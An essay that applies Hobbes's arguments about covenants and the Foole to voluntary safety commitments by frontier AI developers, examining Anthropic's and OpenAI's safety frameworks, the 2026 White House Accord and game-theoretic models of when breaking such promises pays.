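# Covenants without the sword: can voluntary agreements among AI developers be enforced?

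## What Hobbes said about promises without enforcement, and what AI developers have promised

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a government strong enough to punish them. One reason he gave, in chapter 17, is that covenants without the sword "are but words" and give nobody any security. A covenant is, roughly, an agreement that leaves one person trusting another to act later. The sword is the power to punish whoever then fails to act.

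The companies that train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, have made many safety promises since 2023. They have told governments, the public and one another that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the tests and, in some cases, slow down. No statute required most of these promises, so they are usually called voluntary commitments. If Hobbes was right, a government or rival that relies on them has no assurance that they will be kept. How far his argument applies depends on exactly what he claimed.

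### What Hobbes claimed

Hobbes starts from people who have no government over them, a condition that his readers call the state of nature. He describes it as war, by which he means any period when everyone knows that the others are willing to fight, even if no one is fighting. Distrust causes much of the damage. Someone who would happily live within modest bounds tries to get power over his neighbours first, because he cannot count on them to show the same restraint. Frontier developers sometimes give a similar reason for building a technology they consider dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

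Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights, in which each party gives up a freedom in return for something from the other. Two people who swap goods for cash on the spot don't need to trust each other. A contract requires trust when one party performs now and the other later, or when both agree to perform later, and Hobbes calls either arrangement a covenant. If both are to perform later, it is a covenant of mutual trust. Whoever performs first under such a covenant has only the other's word to rely on, and Hobbes thought that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". In his view, people keep their promises because they fear what will follow if they break them.

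The parties need a common power over them both, "with right and force sufficient to compel performance", to create that fear. In Hobbes's account, people establish this power by agreeing with one another to give up the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, who becomes the sovereign. Chapter 15 adds that the sovereign must be able to impose a punishment greater than whatever the parties expect to gain by breaking their word.

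Hobbes's claim is about security. In chapter 17 he grants that people without a sovereign follow the rules of fair dealing when they want to and can do so safely. In chapter 14 he names a second motive for keeping promises besides fear, the pride of a person who wishes to appear not to need to break them, though he thought it too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command. A record of kept promises therefore does not refute him. A developer may publish its test results on time for three years because publishing is little burden, or because its staff believe in it. Hobbes's question is what others could have relied on if the promise had become burdensome to keep. A broken promise does not prove him right either, since people also break contracts that courts enforce.

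In chapter 14, Hobbes also distinguishes contracts, which require an exchange, from gifts, which someone offers for nothing, perhaps hoping for a reputation for generosity. A bare promise of a future gift creates no obligation, because "I will give it tomorrow" shows only that the speaker has not given it yet. He makes an exception where there are other signs that the speaker meant to part with the thing, as when someone offers a prize for the winner of a race. If he did not mean it, he should not have let the others run. Most safety promises resemble both cases, since nobody gave anything in exchange for them, yet people act on them. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice.

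### Who has promised what to whom

The promises fall into five kinds, which differ in how much of an exchange they contain.

A company's safety framework is a published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Meta launched its Frontier AI Framework around the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris in February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford, lists new frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 at about the same time. When Hobbes asked whether a sovereign can be subject to his own laws, he wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." Safety frameworks raise the same difficulty, because each company writes and interprets its own and can amend it.

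AI developers have made some of their promises to governments, which could legislate instead. In July 2023, as the journalist David Sanger (2026) recalls, leading AI companies agreed with President Biden to set up systems to monitor themselves, and a similar pledge followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The American government did not leave the companies alone in exchange for their restraint. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that officials knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that Biden therefore followed up with an executive order.

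Rivals can also make a joint pledge, in a single text that each can cite to the others. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title, which includes the words "Joint Commitment". President Trump also signed, so the Accord is both a joint pledge and partly a pledge to a government.

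*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. The companies made parallel statements rather than a joint pledge, so they had not yet promised each other anything. Hobbes distrusted even real alliances if they rested on shared alarm. He wrote that people who unite against a common enemy fall out over their differing interests once the enemy has gone.

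Joining an industry body usually commits a company to procedures such as meeting, sharing findings and helping write standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Members owe one another participation, which is easier than restraint. But these procedures can lead to stronger obligations. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and American regulators later based formal rules on them.

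The last kind is the conditional pause, a promise to slow or stop some AI development if rivals do the same. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic made a pledge in June 2026 that applied only if every rival joined. Of the five kinds, this comes closest to a covenant of mutual trust. It also closely follows Hobbes's second law of nature, that a person should be willing to give up some liberty "when others are so too" but has no reason to do so alone, because he would only make himself prey. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the pledge because one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. The pledge may be the offer Hobbes recommends and still not change any developer's conduct.

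### Why the sword seldom reaches these promises

Frontier developers have offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of courts, so they are not in Hobbes's state of nature. The law already punishes some harmful uses of AI, regardless of any promises. Wildeford cites a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The American telecommunications regulator pursued the case under a 1991 statute on automated calls. The consultant faced a fine of $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls faced one of $1 million.

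Hobbes asked for a common power with both right and force. The American government has the force, but most of the AI developers' safety promises give it no right to enforce them. The White House Accord, for example, is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times reports, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them, and that it may make sense to turn the controls into law as the technology evolves. Wildeford observes that a company can leave a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason, and may face no consequences if nobody is paying attention. Sanger contrasts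 this with other dangerous industries, noting that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft.

There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary promises. Regulators find it hard to write good rules in advance for harms that researchers barely understand, and Wildeford argues that a voluntary trial shows which practices work before a legislature writes them into law. He also describes how courts can enforce a voluntary promise indirectly. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often consider what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a pledge can become the standard of reasonable care. A company that breaks the pledge can then be liable for the harm its carelessness caused, with the broken promise serving only as evidence.

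Some of those who made promises now want legal enforcement. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei sets out principles for federal legislation, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that only law can bring about general compliance. That is close to Hobbes's conclusion. But a sovereign must remain willing to enforce the rules, as well as able to. Sanger notes that Trump, on taking office, overrode the executive order Biden had issued to back up the 2023 pledge.

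The analogy with the state of nature is weaker for companies than for countries. A company that keeps a promise while its rivals cheat may lose customers or its technical lead, whereas the person in Hobbes's argument may lose his life, so a developer can risk trusting others where that person could not. Between countries, the analogy is nearly exact. Hobbes pictured kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, because no power stands over them. An American statute could bind every American developer and still leave Chinese developers free to continue.

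### What a judge of such a promise has to find out

Five questions follow from Hobbes's argument and from the way developers have drafted their promises. They apply to all five kinds.

1. Who performs first? The first performer bears the cost of an agreement before it knows whether the other side will do its part. Anthropic put itself in something like that position in November 2026, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces, Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The heads of OpenAI answered within hours, UA.News reports, with a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass humans. A proposal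 costs its makers nothing until they act on it.

2. Does breach pay? The judge has to compare what a company would gain by breaking its word with what it would lose. Wildeford describes the gain. If every company keeps strong safety practices, all of them benefit from lower risk and public trust, but a company that drops the practices while its rivals keep them moves faster, spends less and may take their customers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by defecting, and all do worse when all defect.

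3. Can anyone see a breach? No outsider saw the original start date of the training run that Anthropic postponed, the author at Tech Trenches objects, and no outsider will see the day it begins. Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. By November, he writes in his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with some.

4. Who can punish a breach, and would they? Courts and regulators are the obvious candidates, but customers, investors and prospective employees can also make a company pay. Each of them has to notice the breach and care about it. Wildeford thinks that the threat of public anger or new legislation does restrain companies, as long as governments and the public keep watching.

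5. Is the promise lawful, and is it precise enough to break? Rivals who agree to slow down together may run into competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Precision is a matter of wording. In December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies behind the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and a company can plainly fail to do that. The White House also said that each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that aims and misses has broken nothing. Harder still to test is Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, since the only evidence of what Anthropic believes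 would come from Anthropic.

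## Who has to perform first: when Hobbes thinks a promise is void

Whoever acts first under an agreement takes a risk that the other party does not. Hobbes addresses this risk in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, where he sets out when a party to a covenant may refuse to carry it out. OpenAI and Anthropic have written similar conditions into their safety frameworks.

### Hobbes's rule

Hobbes explains in chapter 14 that an obligation begins when a person gives up a right. He may renounce it, without caring who benefits, or transfer it to a particular person. He is then obliged not to hinder those who benefit, and he acts unjustly if he does. A covenant creates such an obligation. When Hobbes calls a covenant void, he means that the obligation has gone, so a party who fails to perform wrongs nobody.

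Hobbes's rule concerns covenants of mutual trust, in which both parties are to perform later. In the state of nature, he writes, such a covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because there is no power they both fear. He "does but betray himself to his enemy", and Hobbes thinks nobody can give up the right to defend his own life.

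If the same two people live under a government, the same covenant binds them. Each knows that the government will make the other perform, so fearing that the other won't is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to go first must do so.

Hobbes then limits the rule to fears that come from something that happened after the parties made the covenant, such as a new action or another sign that one of them does not intend to perform. He argues that whatever did not stop a man from promising should not excuse him from performing. A farmer who agrees to deliver grain to a known cheat, with payment to follow, can refuse on delivery day if he has since learned that the buyer is packing to leave the country, but not merely because the buyer is a cheat.

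Fear at the moment of promising is no excuse either. A prisoner of war who is freed on a promise of ransom must pay it. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. The prisoner got his life in return for his promise, and the prince got an end to the fighting. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that signed a pledge because it feared legislation could not later disown it on that ground.

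All this protects the party who has to go first. Once he has performed, the other party has no more reason for suspicion and must perform too, even without a government. Hobbes defends this claim against a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it sensible to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him.

### How many covenants the rule voids

Readers of Hobbes disagree about how far this leaves people in the state of nature able to bind themselves. The wording of chapter 14 suggests that a covenant of mutual trust is valid until one party gains a new reason to distrust the other. Hobbes had made the same point in *De Cive* (1642), an earlier statement of his political theory, where a note says that a fear is just only if it has some new cause. On this narrow reading, two people with no government over them can make an agreement that stays binding as long as neither gives the other new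 grounds for distrust.

Chapter 15 supports a broader reading. Hobbes writes that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either side fears that the other will not perform, and that nobody can remove the cause of this fear while people remain in their natural condition of war. In his reply to the Foole, he says that mutual promises without security on either side are "no covenants". On this reading, almost every such covenant is void from the start, and it is hard to see why Hobbes required a new cause of fear.

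The broad reading is more plausible if people in the state of nature always have good reason to distrust one another. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), analysed their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, everyone has such a reason before anyone has done anything. Gregory Kavka relied on a weaker assumption in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). He distinguished dominators, who want power over others for its own sake, from moderates, who do not. A moderate who cannot tell which kind of person he is facing has reason to be wary, even if dominators are few.

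In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Jean Hampton pointed out that people who expect to deal with one another again often gain by keeping their word. But if the second party has good reason to perform, the first party has good reason to expect it, and Hobbes loses much of his argument for a sovereign. Hampton's response to this problem was that many people are too short-sighted to see the long-term gain, so others cannot count on them to perform.

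The narrow reading fits chapter 14 better, since Hobbes would not have needed to require a new cause of fear if every covenant were already void. In practice the two readings differ less than they seem to, because Hobbes says that people in the state of nature are "judges of the justness of their own fears". Someone who wants to escape a covenant needs only a new event that he himself finds alarming, and such events are common in a condition of war.

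The difference still matters to anyone drafting an agreement between AI developers. On the broad reading, no wording will help until somebody can enforce the agreement. On the narrow reading, the drafter can specify in advance which events release a party and have someone other than that party decide whether those events have happened.

### How likely the other side has to be to follow

Hobbes does not say how much suspicion is reasonable, but a simple calculation gives one answer. Suppose that performing is worth b to the first performer if the other party follows, and costs c if the other party does not. Not performing is worth zero. If p is the chance that the other party follows, then performing first is worth, on average,

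pb − (1 − p)c.

The expected gain is positive only if p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 4 and c = 6, the threshold is 6/10, so the first performer should go ahead only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to follow. At 70% it expects to gain 1, and at 50% it expects to lose 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any company's position.

Hobbes requires that the fear that voids a covenant have a new cause, one that arises after the covenant is made. A company might sign an agreement when it thinks its rival is 70% likely to follow it, then learn something that lowers its estimate to 50%. On the narrow reading, the company no longer has to perform. If its estimate had been 50% when it signed, it would have to perform and bear the expected loss.

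The threshold also suggests why Hobbes was so pessimistic. When performing alone may mean death, c is very large. If b stays at 4 and c rises to 96, the other party has to be more than 96% likely to follow, and few strangers are that reliable. A company that pauses alone risks much less, and if c is only 1, the threshold falls to 20%. Dividing a pause into stages also lowers the threshold, because each stage puts less at risk.

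The calculation assumes that a developer loses nothing by not performing, yet many people at frontier developers believe that an unrestrained race is itself dangerous. If failing to perform brings a loss of d, the threshold becomes (c − d)/(b + c). With d = 2 and the original figures for b and c, the threshold falls from 60% to 40%. A developer that says the race is dangerous should therefore be willing to go first at worse odds than one that sees no danger.

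### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

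A rival's careless release would count as a new event in Hobbes's sense, since it happens after the promise. But Hobbes releases a party because the other party to the same covenant looks likely to default, and the rival had promised OpenAI nothing. OpenAI made its promise to the public and reserves the right to change it because of what a third party does. This is a little like a borrower telling the bank he may pay less because other borrowers have stopped paying.

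There is still an argument for the clause. Once anyone can get a dangerous capability from one company, a strict safeguard at another prevents less harm but is just as burdensome. This argument holds only to the extent that the two systems are substitutes, and OpenAI itself would decide that.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the line about rivals. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the rest of the document. It says the framework is so weak on how much assurance safeguards must provide that it "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, an outsider would have trouble telling when OpenAI had adjusted a requirement, because the requirement was vague to begin with. OpenAI has kept the framework in place, and described it as still the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on its legal duties, including those under California's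 Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The 2024 edition of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, maintained a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." That version seems to have remained current at least into the autumn, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the newest item on the company's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August.

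An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic will still hold back. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

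Anthropic will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic must again have strong evidence. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions closely follow the logic of the threshold. A developer far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, since nobody will overtake it during the pause, and Anthropic promises to delay in that case. As rivals catch up, a developer that pauses alone loses more, and the promise lapses. Anthropic also promises to delay when its rivals are already careful, but then it is not performing first. The appendix requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worried Hobbes.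 The duty to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

Anthropic argues, for a reason Hobbes would have recognised, that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification, concerning honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

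The first reason is weaker than it looks by Hobbes's test. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. Rivals were already competing with Anthropic when it made its original promise in 2023, so competition alone could not count as a new cause of fear. No rival had agreed to pause in return, so there was also no covenant of mutual trust to become void. Anthropic could more easily appeal to Hobbes's view that someone who is bound only to himself can release himself.

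Its defenders say something close to that. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts, though, that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the same post objects that the old text set out clear conditions for a pause and read as an unconditional commitment. If Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did, it could have said so.

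Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people relied on the old promises and that breaking them made later coordination harder between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. If people did rely on the promise, the case resembles Hobbes's example of a race prize, which the giver owes because he let people compete for it.

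### Who decides whether the condition has been met

A promise that depends on a rival's conduct can still be worth having if someone other than the promisor can tell what the rival has done. But under the clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that would lose out by keeping the promise also decides whether it still applies. Hobbes's people in the state of nature are in the same position, since each judges whether his own fears are justified. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust it.

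Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much room there is for judgement. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

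Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. With a margin that small, competent people can reach either answer in good faith, but under the policy only Anthropic's answer counts.

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The announcement is some evidence against the suspicion that a company will never admit to reaching a threshold when doing so is against its interests.

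It did not settle whether Anthropic now had to delay anything, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. The duty to delay also depends on how close competitors are and how careful they have been. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to determine this and will have to use its best judgement.

The policy does put some checks on that judgement. If Anthropic thinks industry-wide AI risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must set out in its risk report what it knows about those developers. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules make a convenient judgement harder to hide, but they don't give rivals or governments the power to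 overrule it.

Critics have also asked whether Anthropic would do enough while it is ahead. Mowshowitz cites Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic, even while leading, does not meet the standards it recommends to others. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Amodei answered him with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model.

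Anthropic held back again at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same day, it announced that it would delay the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), he said that no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted the postponement. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic is free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover.

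The postponement is better evidence than the appendix for a rival deciding whether to follow, because Anthropic has begun to sacrifice something. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But it has promised only the first six weeks, so a rival that stops in December could be pausing alone in the new year.

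## Whether breaking a promise pays: Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant after the other party has performed, when he already has what he wanted and would only lose by keeping his word. If Hobbes is right, an AI developer that understood its own interests would keep its promises, so people who rely on them have some protection even where no court will enforce them.

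### The Foole's argument

The Foole, named after the fool in the psalm who says in his heart that there is no God, also says that there is no justice. He accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But he thinks that, because everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment, it is reasonable to keep a covenant when that benefits him and break it when it doesn't.

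The Foole finds his argument most convincing when a man would gain so much from breaking a promise that he could ignore not only what other people say about him but "also the power of other men". Hobbes's example is a kingdom. He complains that people who condemn bad faith in everything else have allowed it for the sake of a crown. He also cites a rule from the English lawyer Edward Coke that an heir condemned for treason still inherits the crown, and that the condemnation lapses the moment he does.

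### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes sets aside mutual promises where neither side has any security. He considers only cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make him perform, so the Foole can't plead that he was afraid of being cheated. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) adopts Kavka's distinction between defensive and offensive violation. Someone violates a covenant defensively when he holds back because he expects the other party to cheat, and offensively when he exploits someone who keeps it, as the Foole does.

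Hobbes then argues that a man acts unwisely if he does something he should expect to destroy him, even if an accident he could not have foreseen turns it to his advantage. Someone who sells his house to buy lottery tickets is foolish even if he wins. The Foole therefore can't prove that breaking a promise is reasonable by listing traitors who prospered.

Hobbes's main argument is that a man who breaks his covenants can't count on having allies. In a condition of war, nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates, who expect the same help in return. A man who breaks his covenant "declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so". A group formed for defence will admit him only if its members misjudge him, and won't keep him once they see their mistake. He would die if they threw him out, and although he may be lucky enough to find people who misjudge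 him, he can't reasonably plan on it.

Hobbes answers the example of the kingdom separately. He says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, and that if he does, he teaches others to take the crown from him in the same way.

Hobbes's reply relies on other people noticing a breach, remembering it and refusing to deal with whoever committed it. It does not require the Foole to have a conscience. Critics have mostly asked what happens when other people don't respond this way.

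### The Foole who keeps quiet

Kinch Hoekstra argued in 1997 that Hobbes was mainly answering an explicit Foole, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him. Announcing this is clearly unwise. Peter Hayes objected two years later that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one", as Robson (2015) recounts in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*. Hobbes's wording gives some support to both readings. His Foole speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue", which suggests a man who is usually discreet. But Hobbes also treats the breach itself as a declaration, though it can only inform people who learn of it.

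The philosopher David Hume described the silent type in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His sensible knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, follows it most of the time, and cheats when he safely can. Hume admitted that he would struggle to find an argument that satisfied such a man, and appealed instead to the peace of mind that the knave gives up. Kavka put the same difficulty in terms of odds, arguing that it is rational to cheat if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain is large enough.

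Robson tries to defend Hobbes's conclusion with psychology. A secret covenant-breaker suffers guilt, which is deep at first and accumulates with each breach. If he becomes numb to it, he breaks more covenants and is more likely to be caught. He may also come to believe that everyone else is as untrustworthy as he is, which is a miserable way to live. Little of this applies to a company, which feels no guilt, although its employees may. But a company has trouble keeping a breach secret because, unlike a person acting alone, it usually needs managers to give the instruction and staff to carry it out, and any of them may talk.

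Vanderschraaf imagines a harder case, a Foole who can hide his identity perfectly whenever he cheats. His victims know that someone has cheated them but not who. They can still punish him indirectly by refusing to make covenants with anyone. Similarly, a government that suspected some AI developers of breaking their pledges but could not tell which ones might stop accepting pledges from all of them and legislate instead. This threat would deter each developer only weakly, because the honest developers would be punished too.

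In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier changed the question from whether a particular breach benefits a person to what kind of person it is advantageous to be. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him each time. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that others can partly tell which kind of person they are dealing with, so a constrained maximiser gets offers that a straightforward maximiser doesn't.

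Whether keeping agreements pays depends heavily on what others can see, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that two people who keep their agreement get 3 each, a cheat gets 5 from someone who trusts him, and people who refuse to cooperate get 1 each. If people always recognise a constrained maximiser, he gets 3. A cheat who fools a fraction f of the people he meets gets 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f, which is less than 3 only if he fools fewer than half of them. Gauthier's argument therefore works well among neighbours but badly among strangers. The knave can also still reply that he would do best by only seeming constrained. In *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, Lovett offers a related reading, in which Hobbes makes an unfinished argument for the prudence of binding oneself.

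### When keeping a promise pays over many rounds

Vanderschraaf thinks Hobbes's reply is most naturally read as an argument about repeated dealings. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaching, whatever the other does. If the parties expect to meet again, one who breaches today can lose the other's cooperation later. Hume wrote that anyone who makes a promise accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure".

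Suppose two developers have promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing each new model. Each release is a round. In any round, a developer gets T if it breaches while the other keeps the promise, R if both keep it, and P if both breach. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each developer multiplies the value of the next round by a weight d between 0 and 1, the round after that by d², and so on. The weight is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Each developer keeps the promise until the other breaches, and then never keeps it again.

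A developer that always keeps the promise gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). One that breaches gets T now and P in every later round, so keeping pays if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Rearranging gives d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaching it only if d is at least 0.5. The Foole is therefore wrong at d = 0.8, where keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaching it 9, but right at d = 0.3, where keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaching it about 5.4.

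The calculation assumes that the other developer finds out immediately. Otherwise, the cheat collects 5 in every round until it is discovered. At d = 0.8, a breach that stays hidden for three rounds is worth 14.8, slightly less than keeping the promise, but one that stays hidden for four is worth 16.8. A developer that releases several models a year could go through four rounds before an annual audit caught it.

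It also assumes that the other developer carries out the punishment. Vanderschraaf points out that Hobbes gives no argument for this. If the others go on cooperating with anyone, whatever he has done, the Foole gets 5 in every round, worth 25 at d = 0.8, and would do worse by being honest. If nobody else in the community cooperates, he gains nothing by cooperating alone. Brian Skyrms, whose work Vanderschraaf draws on, concluded that repeated dealings show only that keeping covenants *can* be rational, whereas Hobbes wanted to prove that it always is.

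A known end date also weakens the incentive to keep promises. If everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to keep a promise in that round, because no one can punish a breach afterwards. Everyone can foresee this, so they have no reason to keep a promise in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. Kavka and Skyrms both raised this objection. It applies only if everyone knows the end date, knows that the others know it, and trusts the others' reasoning, and companies rarely know that much. A developer may still suspect that the contest will end soon, which lowers d.

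### A prize that ends the game

The Foole's example of winning a kingdom is a harder case for Hobbes's argument than a hidden breach or a short horizon, because whoever wins the kingdom no longer needs allies. Some people in AI think the contest between developers could end similarly. The first company to build a system that greatly speeds up AI research might use it to build a better one, and pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up. A developer that believes this has to weigh the punishment for a breach against the chance of escaping punishment altogether.

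Take the same payoffs, with d = 0.8, and suppose that a breach also gives the developer a chance q of winning outright. The prize is worth 100 in present terms and replaces everything the developer would have earned in later rounds. It still gets 5 now. If it fails to win, it gets the 4 that later rounds of mutual breach are worth. Breaching is then worth

5 + 100q + 4(1 − q) = 9 + 96q.

Keeping the promise is still worth 15, so breaching is worth more once q exceeds 6/96, or 6.25%. The payoffs are invented, but a developer could find the gamble attractive even if it thought it would fail nine times out of ten.

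In the ordinary repeated game, patience makes people keep their promises. It has much less effect here, because a patient developer also values the prize more. Suppose the prize is worth 25 in every round after the breach, for a total value of 100 at d = 0.8. If d rises to 0.95, keeping the promise is worth 60, breaching without the prize is worth 24, and the prize is worth 475. The threshold rises only to 7.9%, and it never exceeds 8.3%, however patient the developer becomes.

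Rivals can do this calculation too. Each may conclude that the other has good reason to breach, which makes its own promise riskier to keep. The prize therefore weakens the first party's reason to perform, as well as tempting the second to breach.

Hobbes replies that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed. But with a prize this large, a gamble with a 10% chance of success is worth taking even though it will probably fail. Hobbes, however, was thinking of people who die if they fail. Suppose a failed bid leaves the developer with a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 4. Breaching is then worth 5 + 100q − 50(1 − q), or 150q − 45, and is the better choice only if q exceeds 40%.

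A company that loses a technology race does not normally suffer anything like that. It could if a government were ready to punish the attempt, but the reply to the Foole was meant to work without the sword. The race itself might also be so dangerous that a failed bid could end in disaster for everyone, including the company. A developer that believes this has a reason to hold back, but the reason is weaker if it also believes its rival will race anyway.

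Hobbes's other point, that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel, applies to AI if leads don't last. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lead that rivals can erase in months doesn't give a developer the lasting power that a rebel hopes to gain by taking a kingdom. The people most tempted by such power will reply that automated research would make leads last longer. Nobody has yet observed what happens when only one developer has automated research, so past gaps are only limited evidence of how long future leads would last.

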